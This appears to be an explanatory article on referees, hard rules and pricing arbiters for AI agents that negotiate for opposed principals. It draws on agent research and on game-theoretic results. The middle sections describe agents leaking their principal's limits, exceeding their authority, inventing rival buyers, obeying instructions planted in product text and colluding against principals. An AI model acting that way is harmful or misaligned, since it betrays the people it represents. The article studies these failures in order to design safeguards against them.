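# Referees and fixed external rules for AI agents that negotiate for opposing parties

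## Opposed agents and what a referee does

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Some agents now negotiate with each other on behalf of people who want opposite things. For example, a retailer's purchasing agent presses a supplier's agent for a lower price, or a traveller's assistant haggles with a hotel's software. Human commerce handles such conflicts with auction houses, escrow accounts, arbitrators and courts. Nobody has yet settled what the equivalent for agents should be. The options range from a few lines of code that reject illegal offers to a second language model that reviews complaints, and some people doubt that agents need an equivalent at all.

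### The traveller and the hotel

In Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), Babak Hodjat, the technology company's chief AI officer, describes a demonstration he built in which agents negotiate for a traveller and a hotel seller. The traveller will pay at most $1,000 for a Christmas trip to Santa Cruz. The seller lists a package at $1,050 but would accept as little as $910. Neither tells the other their limit.

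The traveller and the hotel seller are the principals, the people or organisations for whom the agents act. Each principal has a private limit, which is the worst terms it would accept. The traveller's is a ceiling of $1,000 and the hotel's is a floor of $910, so a deal is possible at any price p from $910 to $1,000. The traveller gains 1,000 − p and the hotel gains p − 910, so their gains always total $90. They can therefore both do better with a deal than without one, but within that range each extra dollar one gains is a dollar the other loses. If the traveller's ceiling were $900, no price would be acceptable to both, and the right outcome would be no deal.

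That last case matters because the rate of agreement, though a tempting way to score a negotiating agent, doesn't measure whether the agent meets its legal duties to the party it represents. Agency law calls that party the *principal*. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that bargain for their owners, turns five of these duties into checks on the agent's conduct. The agent must never bind its principal to terms worse than the limit, stay within its authority, keep the principal's sensitive facts to itself, make no false claims on the principal's behalf, and keep pursuing remedies when the other side stonewalls.

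Agents have trouble keeping the limit private, and a hotel agent that learns of the $1,000 can hold out for $999. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a study of loyalty in agents that talk to a counterparty, gives the example of a used-car seller who asks $15,000 and would accept $12,000. In one failing reply, the agent tells the buyer that the seller would go as low as $12,000. In another, it withholds the figure but says she is "pretty motivated", which also weakens her bargaining position.

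### What makes something a referee

A referee is any mechanism outside both agents that decides which moves count or what follows from them. Referees vary widely, but most can be classified by whether they prevent violations or punish them, whether they compute their decisions or use judgment, and who can change them.

Prevention relies on hard rules, which something other than the agent enforces, so that a forbidden move has no effect. In the auctions of *WeClawArena* (2026), a test environment for agents with different owners, the seller's agent may award the lot only after the auction software shows that bidding has closed. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) place a proxy between the two agents. The proxy sends back any message that breaks a firm rule, such as an offer that refers to a deadline already past. It passes on doubtful messages, such as an offer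 worse for its sender than the one before, with a note attached.

A penalty rule leaves the move possible but imposes a loss on the side that makes it. For example, the hotel's agent can raise the price after the traveller has accepted, but the hotel then forfeits a deposit. Something similar can happen without a referee. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models repeated dealings in which a seller who quotes above the buyer's reference price loses some of the goodwill that later sales depend on.

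An arbiter is a referee made of ordinary code that works out the terms of the deal from the parties' inputs. Cognizant's arbiter takes the two private limits and returns either a price or the answer that no agreement is possible, and the same inputs always give the same result. An AI judge is a referee that is itself a language model and applies rules with discretion. Discretion is needed for questions that no formula can settle, such as whether the hotel's agent lied when it promised a sea view and the room has only a view of a strip of water between two car parks.

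Negotiation systems differ in who can change the rules. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), a marketplace simulation, the agents submit designs for a mediator and vote on which one governs the session. Hodjat's agents have no such vote. The traveller's mandate, a machine-readable statement of what the agent may agree to, cannot change after the consumer's side creates it, and the pricing rules are in code that both sides have to use. Someone still writes and hosts that code, and the traveller has reason to worry if the hotel's own booking platform does.

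The receiving party's own software can do a referee's work without a third party. *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026), by the MACH Alliance, an industry group for business software, reports on the group's prototype, in which a retailer's agent buys tents from the agents of competing suppliers. Every company runs its own copy of the same rulebook. If an agent makes a counter-offer after the deal has closed, its own company's code blocks the message, and the receiving company's code would block it if it got through.

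### Hard rules and prompt rules

The easiest way to constrain an agent is with a prompt rule, which is given to the agent only as text in its instructions, such as "never pay more than $1,000". The language model receives the rule as input along with everything else in its context, including what the hotel's agent has just written, and then generates its next move. That move usually follows the rule, but nothing guarantees that it will.

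Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a lapse in which a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically cost $1,000, but the agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900. A hard rule, such as a payment service declining any charge above $500, would have blocked the purchase even if the agent had made the same mistake. The case for penalties depends partly on how often agents break rules in their prompts, which has to be measured by experiment.

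The distinction depends on who enforces a rule, more than on how strictly it is worded. An instruction in the prompt is still a prompt rule even if it uses capital letters and threats. The MACH Alliance group protected its buyer's secret ceiling of $94 a tent with an automated test that blocks the software's release if any private figure appears in an outgoing message or in a prompt. The test compares numerical values instead of searching for text because the group had caught a private figure leaking in unexpected forms. The test is not a referee, since it is a safeguard inside one company, but it also enforces a limit in a way the model's choice of words cannot affect.

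### What can go wrong

The iPhone purchase is an example of the simplest kind of failure, in which an agent exceeds its authority. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and the seller's agent may have only named a price.

Manipulation does need a referee. It means getting the other agent to act against its principal by deception, pressure or planted instructions. The hotel's agent might invent a rival guest who is about to book (deception), or repeat an ultimatum until the traveller's agent gives in (pressure). *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* counts giving in to false urgency or repetition as a separate failure from leaking, because an agent can keep every secret and still give in. A planted instruction is a command hidden in text that looks like a product description, and the model that reads it may obey. This has no close human counterpart, and it is why the MACH Alliance prototype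 treats every supplier's prose as suspect. If the hotel's agent asks for the traveller's ceiling without deception or pressure and gets it, the traveller's agent has failed to keep a confidence but has not been manipulated.

Collusion is coordination between agents, or between an agent and the referee, that harms a principal or a third party. Its three kinds need different remedies.

- Competitors can collude against the other side. Three hotels' agents all stop discounting at $990, and the traveller pays for it. The agreement may be tacit, with no message between them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a classification of failures among agents with private information, includes tacit collusion among car sellers, and also auctions with shill bidders, who bid only to push up the price.
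- Two opposed agents can collude against a principal. The traveller's agent and the hotel's agent get on well and settle on terms that one of their principals would have refused. Cognizant's demonstration bars agents from filling in the mandate for this reason, lest they be "too kind to each other". No plot is necessary. Developers train language models to be agreeable, and two agreeable negotiators can give away what does not belong to them.
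- A party can collude with the referee. An arbiter that holds both limits knows that the traveller would pay $1,000, and a hint to the hotel could be worth up to $90 on one booking. Hodjat concludes that arbiters will have to come from third-party companies that both sides trust, which names the requirement without saying how to meet it.

Agents commonly bargain badly even when they obey every rule and meet an honest opponent. The study behind the Stanford HAI article found that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers in an even match, and weaker seller agents lost up to 14% of profit. In early runs of the tent prototype, when no rival supplier was competitive, the buyer's agent settled at an average of $91.88 and paid its full $94 ceiling in 3 runs out of 20. All of those deals were within policy, so a referee that checks moves would have nothing to object to, though one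 that sets the price might.

### Why opposed parties would want an outside rule

A careful traveller can put safeguards on her own agent, but they bind only her side. She and the hotel cannot inspect each other's agents, so each would have to trust the other to show restraint.

Privacy makes this worse because each side gains by pretending its limit is tighter than it is. If the traveller's agent claims a ceiling of $900 and the hotel's agent claims a floor of $1,000, the two sides can lose a deal that both wanted and that was worth $90 to them together. A trusted outsider that sees both real limits can at least report that they overlap, without disclosing either number.

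In Xie's model, even two agents that apply the same rule of fairness, an equal split of the gains, may fail to trade, because each applies it to its own estimate of what the item is worth to the buyer. If the hotel's agent believes that the traveller values the trip at $1,100, for example, an equal split above its $910 floor gives a price of $1,005, which is more than she will pay. Xie adds that verification restores such a trade only when it covers the point in dispute. Proof that the hotel's agent ran its stated rule (an attestation) would not restore the trade if the traveller disputes the agent's estimate.

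Another risk is that a party agrees and does not perform. An outside rule protects most against this when both sides accept it. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, agents can hand a trade to a mediator. If both do, the mediator executes the trade and neither can defect. If neither does, the trade is what the instructions call a "normal unenforceable trade". If only one does, the other can still act as it likes, and the mediator's response depends on the chosen design.

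Cognizant's article lists drawbacks to using a referee: the integration work, the risk that the referee becomes a bottleneck, and the loss of useful improvisation, since any change in requirements means a new deal. People buy most things without an arbitrator, and some dealings between agents will presumably happen without one too.

### What the connection standards govern

Agents connect largely through two open standards. Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to one another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces A2A to four objects: an agent card, which is a file that identifies an agent and describes what it can do and how to reach it; a task; the messages about the task; and the artifact that the task produces. A2A treats the other agent as opaque,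 meaning that its model, memory and plans are hidden.

A2A does have hard rules. A task that has finished, failed or been cancelled stays that way, and sending it another message produces an error. The standard also requires an authorisation check on every operation, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains, and version 1.0 introduced signed agent cards, which help a hotel prove its identity. None of these rules cover the offers. The hotel's agent could quote $1,050, then $2,000, then invent a rival guest, all in valid A2A messages. Albayaydh and Zhao say both standards cover "transport and discovery, not strategic correctness".

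MCP leaves more to developers. Under its November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), they should build consent and access controls themselves, because MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The July 2026 revision went further, shifting critical security duties to developers and platform operators, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*.

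Other projects are trying to add what A2A and MCP leave out. The tent prototype used A2A to carry its messages but needed a separate standard for offers, counter-offers and acceptances. The one it used was a draft that its publishers mark as not for production. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles authority to pay. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) announced a standard for legal terms, arguing that a deal between two agents typically lacks verifiable terms, a clear jurisdiction and a path to recourse. The association has an interest in saying so, but neither A2A nor MCP supplies those things.

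### How far agents had begun to deal with each other

More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, up from some 50 a year earlier, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. The number of supporters is a poor measure of bargaining, though, because in some uses both programs are helping the same person. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), published when the standard moved to that body in August, describes Huawei's phone assistant passing tasks to apps and WeChat starting calls at an assistant's request. Google Cloud and PayPal come closer to the hotel example, with shopping agents and merchants' agents that communicate about products, prices and orders.

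There is less evidence of real haggling. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported in July that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals at scale. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) describes Project Deal, an internal trial at Anthropic in which agents for 69 employees closed 186 deals with no human intervention during the talks. The deals were worth a little over $4,000 in all, or about $22 each. Hodjat wrote in September 2026 that systems in which agents complete transactions were "not practical yet", mainly because people do not trust them with binding prices. His hotel booking in Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), published in November, was still a demonstration. So by late 2026 agents from different companies were talking to each other in production,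 but agents with power to bind opposed principals seem to have been mostly in trials, with supplier contracts the most likely exception.

### Five views of what should constrain them

The first view is that hard rules should block illegal moves and leave the bargaining otherwise free. A more restrictive view is that code, rather than the agents, should set the terms, including the price, from the parties' private limits. Advocates of penalties would allow bad moves but penalize them. Others would appoint an AI judge because they think no rulebook written in advance can foresee every trick or misunderstanding. The last view is that if developers can build negotiators that are loyal, honest and hard to fool, an outside referee may add little beyond expense.

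## The case for allowing only legal moves

Chess software allows terrible moves but rejects illegal ones. People who favour hard rules think a referee for AI agents should work the same way. The hotel's agent could open at $1,050 and stall, and the traveller's agent could concede too quickly, but an offer made out of turn or after the deadline would have no effect.

Supporters mainly argue that neither side controls the other's agent. A traveller, for example, won't know if the hotel replaces its agent overnight, but a rule that blocks illegal moves would bind the replacement too. Supporters also like that each principal keeps its own strategy, and that the rulebook can stay short because it doesn't have to define a good deal.

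### Rules of encounter and social laws

Research on such rules is decades older than language models. In 1994 the computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin used the term "rules of encounter" for the conventions under which programs with different owners make deals. They imagined designers from rival companies at a standards meeting. No company would let the others decide how its program bargains, but they could all agree on what kinds of deals the programs may make, and that choice affects which strategies work well.

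In one of their examples, two postmen can save walking by pooling their letters. Each would otherwise walk a loop 8 units long. If both declare all their letters, they toss a coin and one of them walks the loop for both, so each expects to walk 4 units. Now suppose the first postman hides a letter for a nearby house, which makes his round look only 6 units long. If a deal must divide the letters between them, he can refuse any deal that sends him round the whole loop. The other postman then delivers all the declared letters, and the first postman walks 2 units to deliver the hidden one.

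The designers can remove the reward for this lie by changing which deals are legal. Under the new rule, one postman takes all the declared letters, and a weighted coin decides which. Given what the two have declared, the liar has a 3/8 chance of walking the loop and otherwise walks his 2 units, so he expects to walk 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 units. He would have done better to tell the truth. The new rule deters this lie, which an appeal to honesty could not do, but lotteries don't remove every profitable lie.

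Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied robots that share a building. It is unrealistic for a single programmer to coordinate all the robots when they belong to many people. Stanford, for example, had a plan for about 100 robots that members of a department would program individually. If the robots instead negotiated whenever two of them were about to collide, they might be negotiating at every step. A law requiring every robot to keep to the right prevents all head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation. Each programmer gives up some possible routes and in return can rely on how the other robots will behave.

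The guarantee holds only if every programmer obeys the law. That is reasonable to assume for a law like keeping right, since nobody gains from a collision, but not for a law against reopening an agreed price when a hotel could earn more by breaking it. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that the theory assumed agents obey the designer's law, and that following some laws may be irrational when each agent has a different designer.

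### Electronic institutions

Electronic institutions add enforcement. In *Communicating Open Systems*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues present them as the software counterpart of the institutions that coordinate people. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) assume that participants come from different developers and may break the rules or even commit fraud, so the institution can't depend on good behaviour.

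The designer of an institution first defines roles, such as buyer and seller, and scenes, which are meetings with a fixed procedure. Each state of a scene has a list of messages that particular roles may send next, and conditions can narrow that list. In Esteva and colleagues' example, a double auction where buyers and sellers both submit prices, the designer can specify that buyers may accept only the lowest offer once a round's prices are in. The rules also control movement between scenes. Traders first enter a meeting room, where a manager matches those interested in the same goods, and then move to a trading room as buyers or sellers.

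AMELI is the software that applies the rulebook. Outside agents can't contact one another directly. Each communicates only with its own governor, a program that belongs to the institution, and a message takes the following route:

1. The agent asks its governor to send the message.
2. The governor forwards it to the scene manager, another of the institution's programs, which compares it with the rulebook and with what has happened in the scene so far.
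3. If the message is valid, the scene manager passes it to the recipients' governors, which deliver it, and the scene moves to its next state.
4. If it is invalid, the sender's governor reports the failure, and the other agents never receive the message.

In one run, a buyer called BIGWire tried to order zero units at 18 euros each. The order broke a condition in the rulebook, so the scene manager did not pass it on.

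AMELI requires only that agents can open a communication channel. It also reads its rulebook from a file, so the same software could run a fish auction or a hotel market. Both features suit the case for hard rules, because the referee doesn't depend on how the agents were built.

Duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions. When a buyer accepts an offer, its governor can record the debt and clear it once the buyer pays. But the governor only filters messages, so it can't make the buyer pay. Time limits help a little, since the scene can move on if nobody acts, but an unpaid seller still needs another remedy, such as a deposit.

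Naftaly Minsky's law-governed interaction also enforces rules, but without a scene manager. Each agent has a controller that intercepts its messages. All the controllers apply the same law, and each decides using only the message and its record of that agent's past. For example, the traveller's controller could start with a balance of $1,000, subtract each payment and block any that exceeds what is left. This avoids the bottleneck of a central server, but a rule such as "accept only the lowest offer" depends on what other agents have done, so the controllers need extra messages to apply it. Both sides also have to trust the controllers.

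### A checker for Agent2Agent messages

Albayaydh and Zhao built a proxy in 2026 that applies this design to language models that communicate over A2A. Their bargaining format has three message types. An offer includes its turn number, the deadline and the share of each good that the sender would keep. An acceptance identifies the offer being accepted, and an exit message ends the talks with a reason code.

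The checker then applies rules that hold throughout the negotiation. Each offer's turn number must be one higher than the previous message's. The deadline is fixed when the task begins, and neither agent can move it. An agent may not make an offer that is worse for itself two turns in a row without giving a reason. If the checker sends back a message, the agent can correct it and try again. The checker logs every message and its verdict, including doubtful messages it lets through, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. To cover another kind of negotiation, a developer only has to supply a new set of formats and rules, and the paper includes one for sealed-bid auctions.

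Albayaydh and Zhao tested the checker on a bargaining problem with two goods, A and B, and 100 units of each. One agent gets 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B, and the other gets the reverse. If each takes all of the good it prefers, they get 200 points apiece, or 400 in total, the highest possible total. If they split both goods evenly, they get 150 apiece, or 300 in total. Efficiency is the total divided by 400, so an even split scores 0.75.

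Two small models from Meta's Llama family bargained under three conditions, with 30 trials of each. The agents either talked freely, used the message format without the checker, or used the format with the checker running. Both agents in a trial used the same model.

| Model | Condition | Trials with a deal | Mean efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free talk | 90% (about 97% after an audit) | 0.753 | 0.102 |
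| Llama 3.1 8B | Format only | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Format and checker | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free talk | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Format only | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Format and checker | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

The checker made outcomes more uniform, cutting the standard deviation by 45% for Llama 3.1 and 12% for Scout compared with the format alone. Average efficiency rose for Llama 3.1 and fell slightly for Scout. With 30 trials per condition, chance could easily have produced either change in the average, as well as Scout's narrower spread. The solid result is that the checker made Llama 3.1, the weaker model, more predictable. Albayaydh and Zhao had expected a larger benefit. Their results don't include a count of rejected messages, so it is hard to tell which of the checker's rules mattered.

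The message format seems to have helped Scout more than the checker did, since efficiency had already risen from 0.761 to 0.835 without any checking. The format's effect on the number of deals is smaller than it looks. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failed free-talk trials for Llama 3.1 and found that two had ended in real agreements that their scoring program missed. In the third, an agent had attached an acceptance to its own counter-offer.

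Llama 3.1's deals were worth barely more than an even split, and the checker couldn't reject them because an even split is legal. A supporter of hard rules would say finding a better deal is the agents' job. The experiment is weaker evidence about opponents who cheat, since neither agent had instructions to cheat.

### When the agents change

If a hard rule works from outside the agents, it should still work when someone replaces them. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested this in a simulated mining settlement, where five inhabitants have duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. They don't negotiate for opposing principals, but a ledger referees every act they attempt, accepting or refusing it after comparing it with the actual state of the settlement.

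The researchers chose five properties in advance. There must be a single accepted history, and every invalid act must be refused with a machine-readable reason. The record alone must be enough to reconstruct each inhabitant's duties. The ledger must never count the same work twice or accept a false claim that a duty is complete.

They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to control the inhabitants instead of the hand-written programs. In quiet weeks the ledger accepted 16 to 18 acts per run from the original programs and 321 to 429 from the language model. When a resource was already reserved, the original programs tried to use it about 40 times per run, while the language model stopped after one to three attempts. Despite these differences in behaviour, all five properties held in all 12 runs with the language model.

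The experiments tested some of those properties harder than others. The language model claimed 2,581 times to have completed a duty, and every claim was true, so the ledger never had to refuse a false one. Another experiment tested its handling of invalid acts much more heavily. The researchers fed the original programs a false report about a batch of ore that had never existed, and programs set to trust the source made roughly 900 futile attempts per run to act on it. The ledger refused all 5,455 attempts, which kept the record correct but didn't prevent the wasted effort. Similarly, a traveller's agent given false information might spend all day trying to book a room that doesn't exist, and a referee could block every booking but wouldn't find her another room.

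One could object that the ledger refused invalid acts because its designers built it to. Marsden and colleagues reply that engineers also design databases to stay consistent, and that the useful question is whether they do so under load. That is a fair answer for the properties that the study tested under real load. However, none of the agents had any reason to look for a way around the ledger, as the researchers point out, and a hotel's agent might have one. The evidence also comes from only one simulated world, with one substitute model and three runs per condition.

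### Rules cannot foresee every case

A more serious objection is that nobody can list every legal move in advance. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe a similar problem with the expert systems of the 1980s, which reasoned from hand-written rules. Developers could trace every step, but the systems failed on questions outside their rules, and adding rules by hand was too slow.

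A referee's rulebook can be too narrow or too loose. Suppose the hotel and the traveller would both prefer a late checkout to $20 off the price. If the message format has no field for checkout times, the agents can't make that deal. But if the format includes a free-text box, the hotel's agent can use it to invent a rival guest without breaking any rule. Albayaydh and Zhao concede that their checker catches only violations that someone can specify, and misses manipulation in messages that follow the format.

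A rule can also be wrong from the start. Under one of the checker's own rules, the shares of each good in the two agents' latest offers may not add up to more than 100%. The rule is presumably meant to stop the agents from dividing up more than exists. But each offer states what its sender would keep, so if one agent asks for 60% of A and the other replies by asking for 60% as well, the total is 120%. Software that enforces the rule as written would treat that reply as illegal, although the agents are only haggling.

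A referee that works from a list of permitted moves rejects any move the list's authors didn't foresee. This may block a deal both parties wanted, but it also keeps them from being bound by terms nobody considered. Updating the list can also be easy, since both AMELI and the A2A checker can load new rules without anyone rewriting the software.

Another reply is to write fewer rules. Shoham and Tennenholtz compare two traffic laws for robots on a grid. The stricter law prevents collisions by making every robot follow the same winding route through every square, but on a grid of 100 by 100 squares a robot may need 9,999 moves to reach the square next to it. The looser law, which uses one-way lanes and priority rules at junctions, also prevents collisions and lets robots choose routes close to the shortest. It requires robots to detect their neighbours, so how much freedom a law can allow depends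 on what the agents can perceive. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) propose a general standard of choosing, among the laws that let agents achieve their goals, one that constrains them least, so that they can adapt when their abilities or aims change.

Finding such a law is difficult. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that deriving a useful law from the agents' abilities and possible goals is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly, though they also identified conditions that make the problem manageable. In practice, people will write most rulebooks by hand and fix them after something goes wrong. That may be good enough for deadlines, turn order and spending limits, but it is much less promising for lies, because a rulebook can't list every false thing a hotel might say about a room.

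### Rules are not neutral

The other major objection is that a rulebook can favour one side even if it applies to both equally. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, tested this by changing only the rules of a small market. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome was three trades per round, with total gains of 120. Software capped any bid above the buyer's value and raised any asking price below the seller's cost, so no agent could trade at a loss.

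Chupilkin ran ten markets of five rounds for each of four language models under each of five sets of rules. These are the averages across the models:

| Rules | How agents trade | Share of possible gains achieved | Trades per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | All submit sealed prices, and software matches them | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive in turn and accept an offer or post one | 71.5% | 2.42 |
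| Posted offer | Sellers post prices, and buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Posted bid | Buyers post prices, and sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | Buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, and each names one price | 56.4% | 1.91 |

The rules also determined how the gains were split. Buyers received 83.7% of them when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3% when buyers did. The side that posted prices tended to make them attractive enough for the other side to accept, which gave away most of the gains. So a platform can shift most of the gains from one side to the other by choosing which side posts prices.

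The effect of the rules depended on the model too. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 81.0% of the possible gains in bilateral bargaining and 35.2% in the continuous double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 33.2% in bargaining and 81.4% in the auction. So a rulebook that works well today could work badly after the parties upgrade their agents. The experiment used only one set of values and costs, and Chupilkin warns against treating the exact figures as stable. But the differences are large for such a simple market, and hard limits on what each agent could bid did not prevent them.

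Supporters of hard rules can accept all this. Agents always trade under some procedure, and the procedure in this experiment most like private haggling lost more than two-fifths of the possible gains and divided the rest roughly equally. If the rules are public, the parties can at least test them for bias before they join. That helps the traveller only if she has a say in the rules or can go elsewhere. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's standards meeting included every company that built agents, but a meeting about hotel bookings might include three hotel chains and no travellers, and the referee would then enforce the chains' preferred rules as reliably as fair ones.

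## The case for letting code set the terms

A hotel can follow every rule about messages and still talk an easily persuaded agent into paying $999. Some designers conclude that agents shouldn't negotiate the price at all. They would let language models search for hotels, compare rooms and ask questions freely, because none of that binds anyone, and have ordinary code set anything binding, including the price and the payment.

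The best argument for letting code set the terms is that they no longer depend on how well an agent bargains. A formula gives the same price to a traveller with a cheap agent and to one with the best agent available, and the hotel can't change that price with flattery or by claiming that another guest wants the room. Chupilkin's market experiment offers some support, since traders achieved far more of the possible gains when software matched their sealed prices than when they bargained in pairs.

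### How Cognizant's arbiter works

Cognizant's September 2026 design separates talking from committing:

1. The traveller's side creates the fixed mandate, which states what she wants and her private ceiling.
2. Her agents consult travel sites. Any price that comes up in these conversations is only information.
3. When she is ready to buy, her agent asks the arbiter to open a negotiation. Each seller answers with a sealed bid. A conventional program supplies the number, so the seller's language model can't choose it.
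4. If the bid allows a deal, the arbiter returns a binding offer from that seller.
5. The traveller approves one of the offers in a separate step. Only then does the system hold her money, confirm the room and issue a receipt.

The pricing rule needs three numbers: the buyer's ceiling B, the seller's floor S and the list price. The arbiter first takes U, the lower of the ceiling and the list price. If S is above U, there is no deal. Otherwise the price is

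price = floor((U + S) / 2),

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole cent. In the running example, the ceiling is $1,000 and the list price is $1,050, so U is $1,000. The hotel's floor is $910, which gives a price of $955, and each side gains $45. Because of the list price, a traveller with a generous budget doesn't pay for her generosity in full. With a ceiling of $1,200, U would be $1,050 and the price $980.

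Neither side receives the other's limit, but either side that knows the formula can calculate it from the price and its own limit. A traveller with a $1,000 ceiling who is offered $955 can double the offer and subtract her ceiling to get the hotel's floor, $910. Cognizant concedes that the final price can reveal information about the limits, and here it reveals them to within a cent, which matters if the two ever deal again. The version that Cognizant showed in November restricts repeated negotiations over identical booking conditions, so that an agent can't find the hotel's floor by trying one ceiling after another. This restriction helps only while the attempts fail, because one successful attempt is enough to calculate the floor.

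### Why the midpoint

The formula is a special case of a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Nash set out four conditions for a reasonable bargain:

- No other deal would make one side better off without hurting the other.
- Two parties in identical positions get identical shares.
- The units in which each party measures its gains make no difference.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference either.

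He proved that only one rule meets all four. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would have without a deal.

At a price p, the arbiter counts the buyer's gain as U − p and the seller's as p − S. The product can be rewritten as

(U − p)(p − S) = ((U − S)/2)² − (p − (U + S)/2)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the price, and the second can only reduce the total. The product is therefore largest when the second term is zero, which happens at the midpoint, p = (U + S)/2. At $955 the product is 45 × 45 = 2,025. At $940 it is 60 × 30 = 1,800, and at $990 it is 10 × 80 = 800.

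The even split assumes that each extra dollar matters as much to a party as the last and that both parties have equal bargaining weight. If the buyer's weight is w and the seller's is 1 − w, the price becomes wS + (1 − w)U, so a buyer with a weight of two-thirds would pay $940. Equal weights are the natural choice between strangers, but whoever maintains the code could choose others. Cognizant lets developers read the arbiter's source code, which makes a formula that favors one side easier to catch, as long as the published code is the code that runs.

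The rule also reduces everything to price. Cognizant notes that it may not represent timing, quality, cancellation terms, loyalty benefits or risk. An arbiter could in principle handle several issues at once, perhaps better than the agents. In Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining problem, code that knew both sides' preferences could have found the best division, while the language models' deals fell well short of it on average. But the code would need both sides to state their preferences honestly, which is hard to secure even when each side reports only a single number.

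### The reward for misreporting

Nash's solution takes the two parties' preferences as known. An arbiter has only their reports. Suppose that the traveller considers reporting a ceiling of $930, and the hotel considers reporting a floor of $970:

| | Hotel reports $910 (true) | Hotel reports $970 |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller reports $1,000 (true) | Price $955. Traveller gains $45, hotel $45 | Price $985. Traveller gains $15, hotel $75 |
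| Traveller reports $930 | Price $920. Traveller gains $80, hotel $10 | No deal. Both gain nothing |

A party can get a better price by lying about its limit if the other side is honest. If both lie, the arbiter can't distinguish the result from a case in which no deal was possible. Cognizant acknowledges that nothing in the design protects against misreported limits. Keeping language models away from the numbers doesn't help, because the principals can lie themselves. The traveller can type $930, and the hotel's programmers can add $60 to the floor.

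An arbiter removes the advantage of having a better negotiating agent, but the two sides are unlikely to be equally good at choosing what to report to it. A person who fills in a box marked "maximum budget" may well enter her real maximum, while a hotel chain can employ analysts to decide how far to overstate the lowest price it will accept.

How much would be lost if both sides shaded their reports skilfully? Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed almost this situation. A buyer and a seller submit sealed offers, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. Suppose that the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each party knows only its own. A higher offer wins the buyer some extra deals, but it also raises the price, by half the increase, in every deal she would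 have made anyway. At her best offer, the two effects balance. In the equilibrium, where neither side can do better given what the other is doing,

- the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12, and
- the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4.

The buyer's offer reaches the seller's ask only when v − c is at least 1/4. When the gap is positive but smaller, they miss a deal that would have benefited both.

The average gain per meeting would be 1/6 if every worthwhile deal went through, and in this equilibrium it is 9/64, or about 84% of that. Only 56% of the worthwhile deals happen, but the missed ones are the least valuable. The running example would be one of the casualties. If each side knew only that the other's limit lay somewhere between $800 and $1,200, all values being equally likely, the traveller would offer about $967 and the hotel would ask about $973. They would walk away from $90 over a difference of less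 than $7. (This leaves the list price aside.)

The 84% figure is based on the assumption that both sides calculate perfectly and expect the same of each other. The same rule has other equilibria, some much worse.

### No pricing rule avoids the problem

One might hope that a cleverer formula would make honesty pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can do so without giving something else up. They considered one buyer and one seller whose values are independent and could fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

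- Honest reporting is an equilibrium.
- Each side, knowing its own value, expects not to lose by taking part.
- The good changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.
- No outsider puts in money.

The theorem covers haggling as well as formulas, by an argument economists call the revelation principle. For any bargaining procedure, a referee could ask both sides for their true values, work out what they would have done under that procedure, and impose the result. Neither side would have a reason to lie, since the referee would already shade their offers in whatever way helped them. So if some way of bargaining reached every worthwhile deal, a formula that gave neither side a reason to lie could too, and the theorem rules out such a formula.

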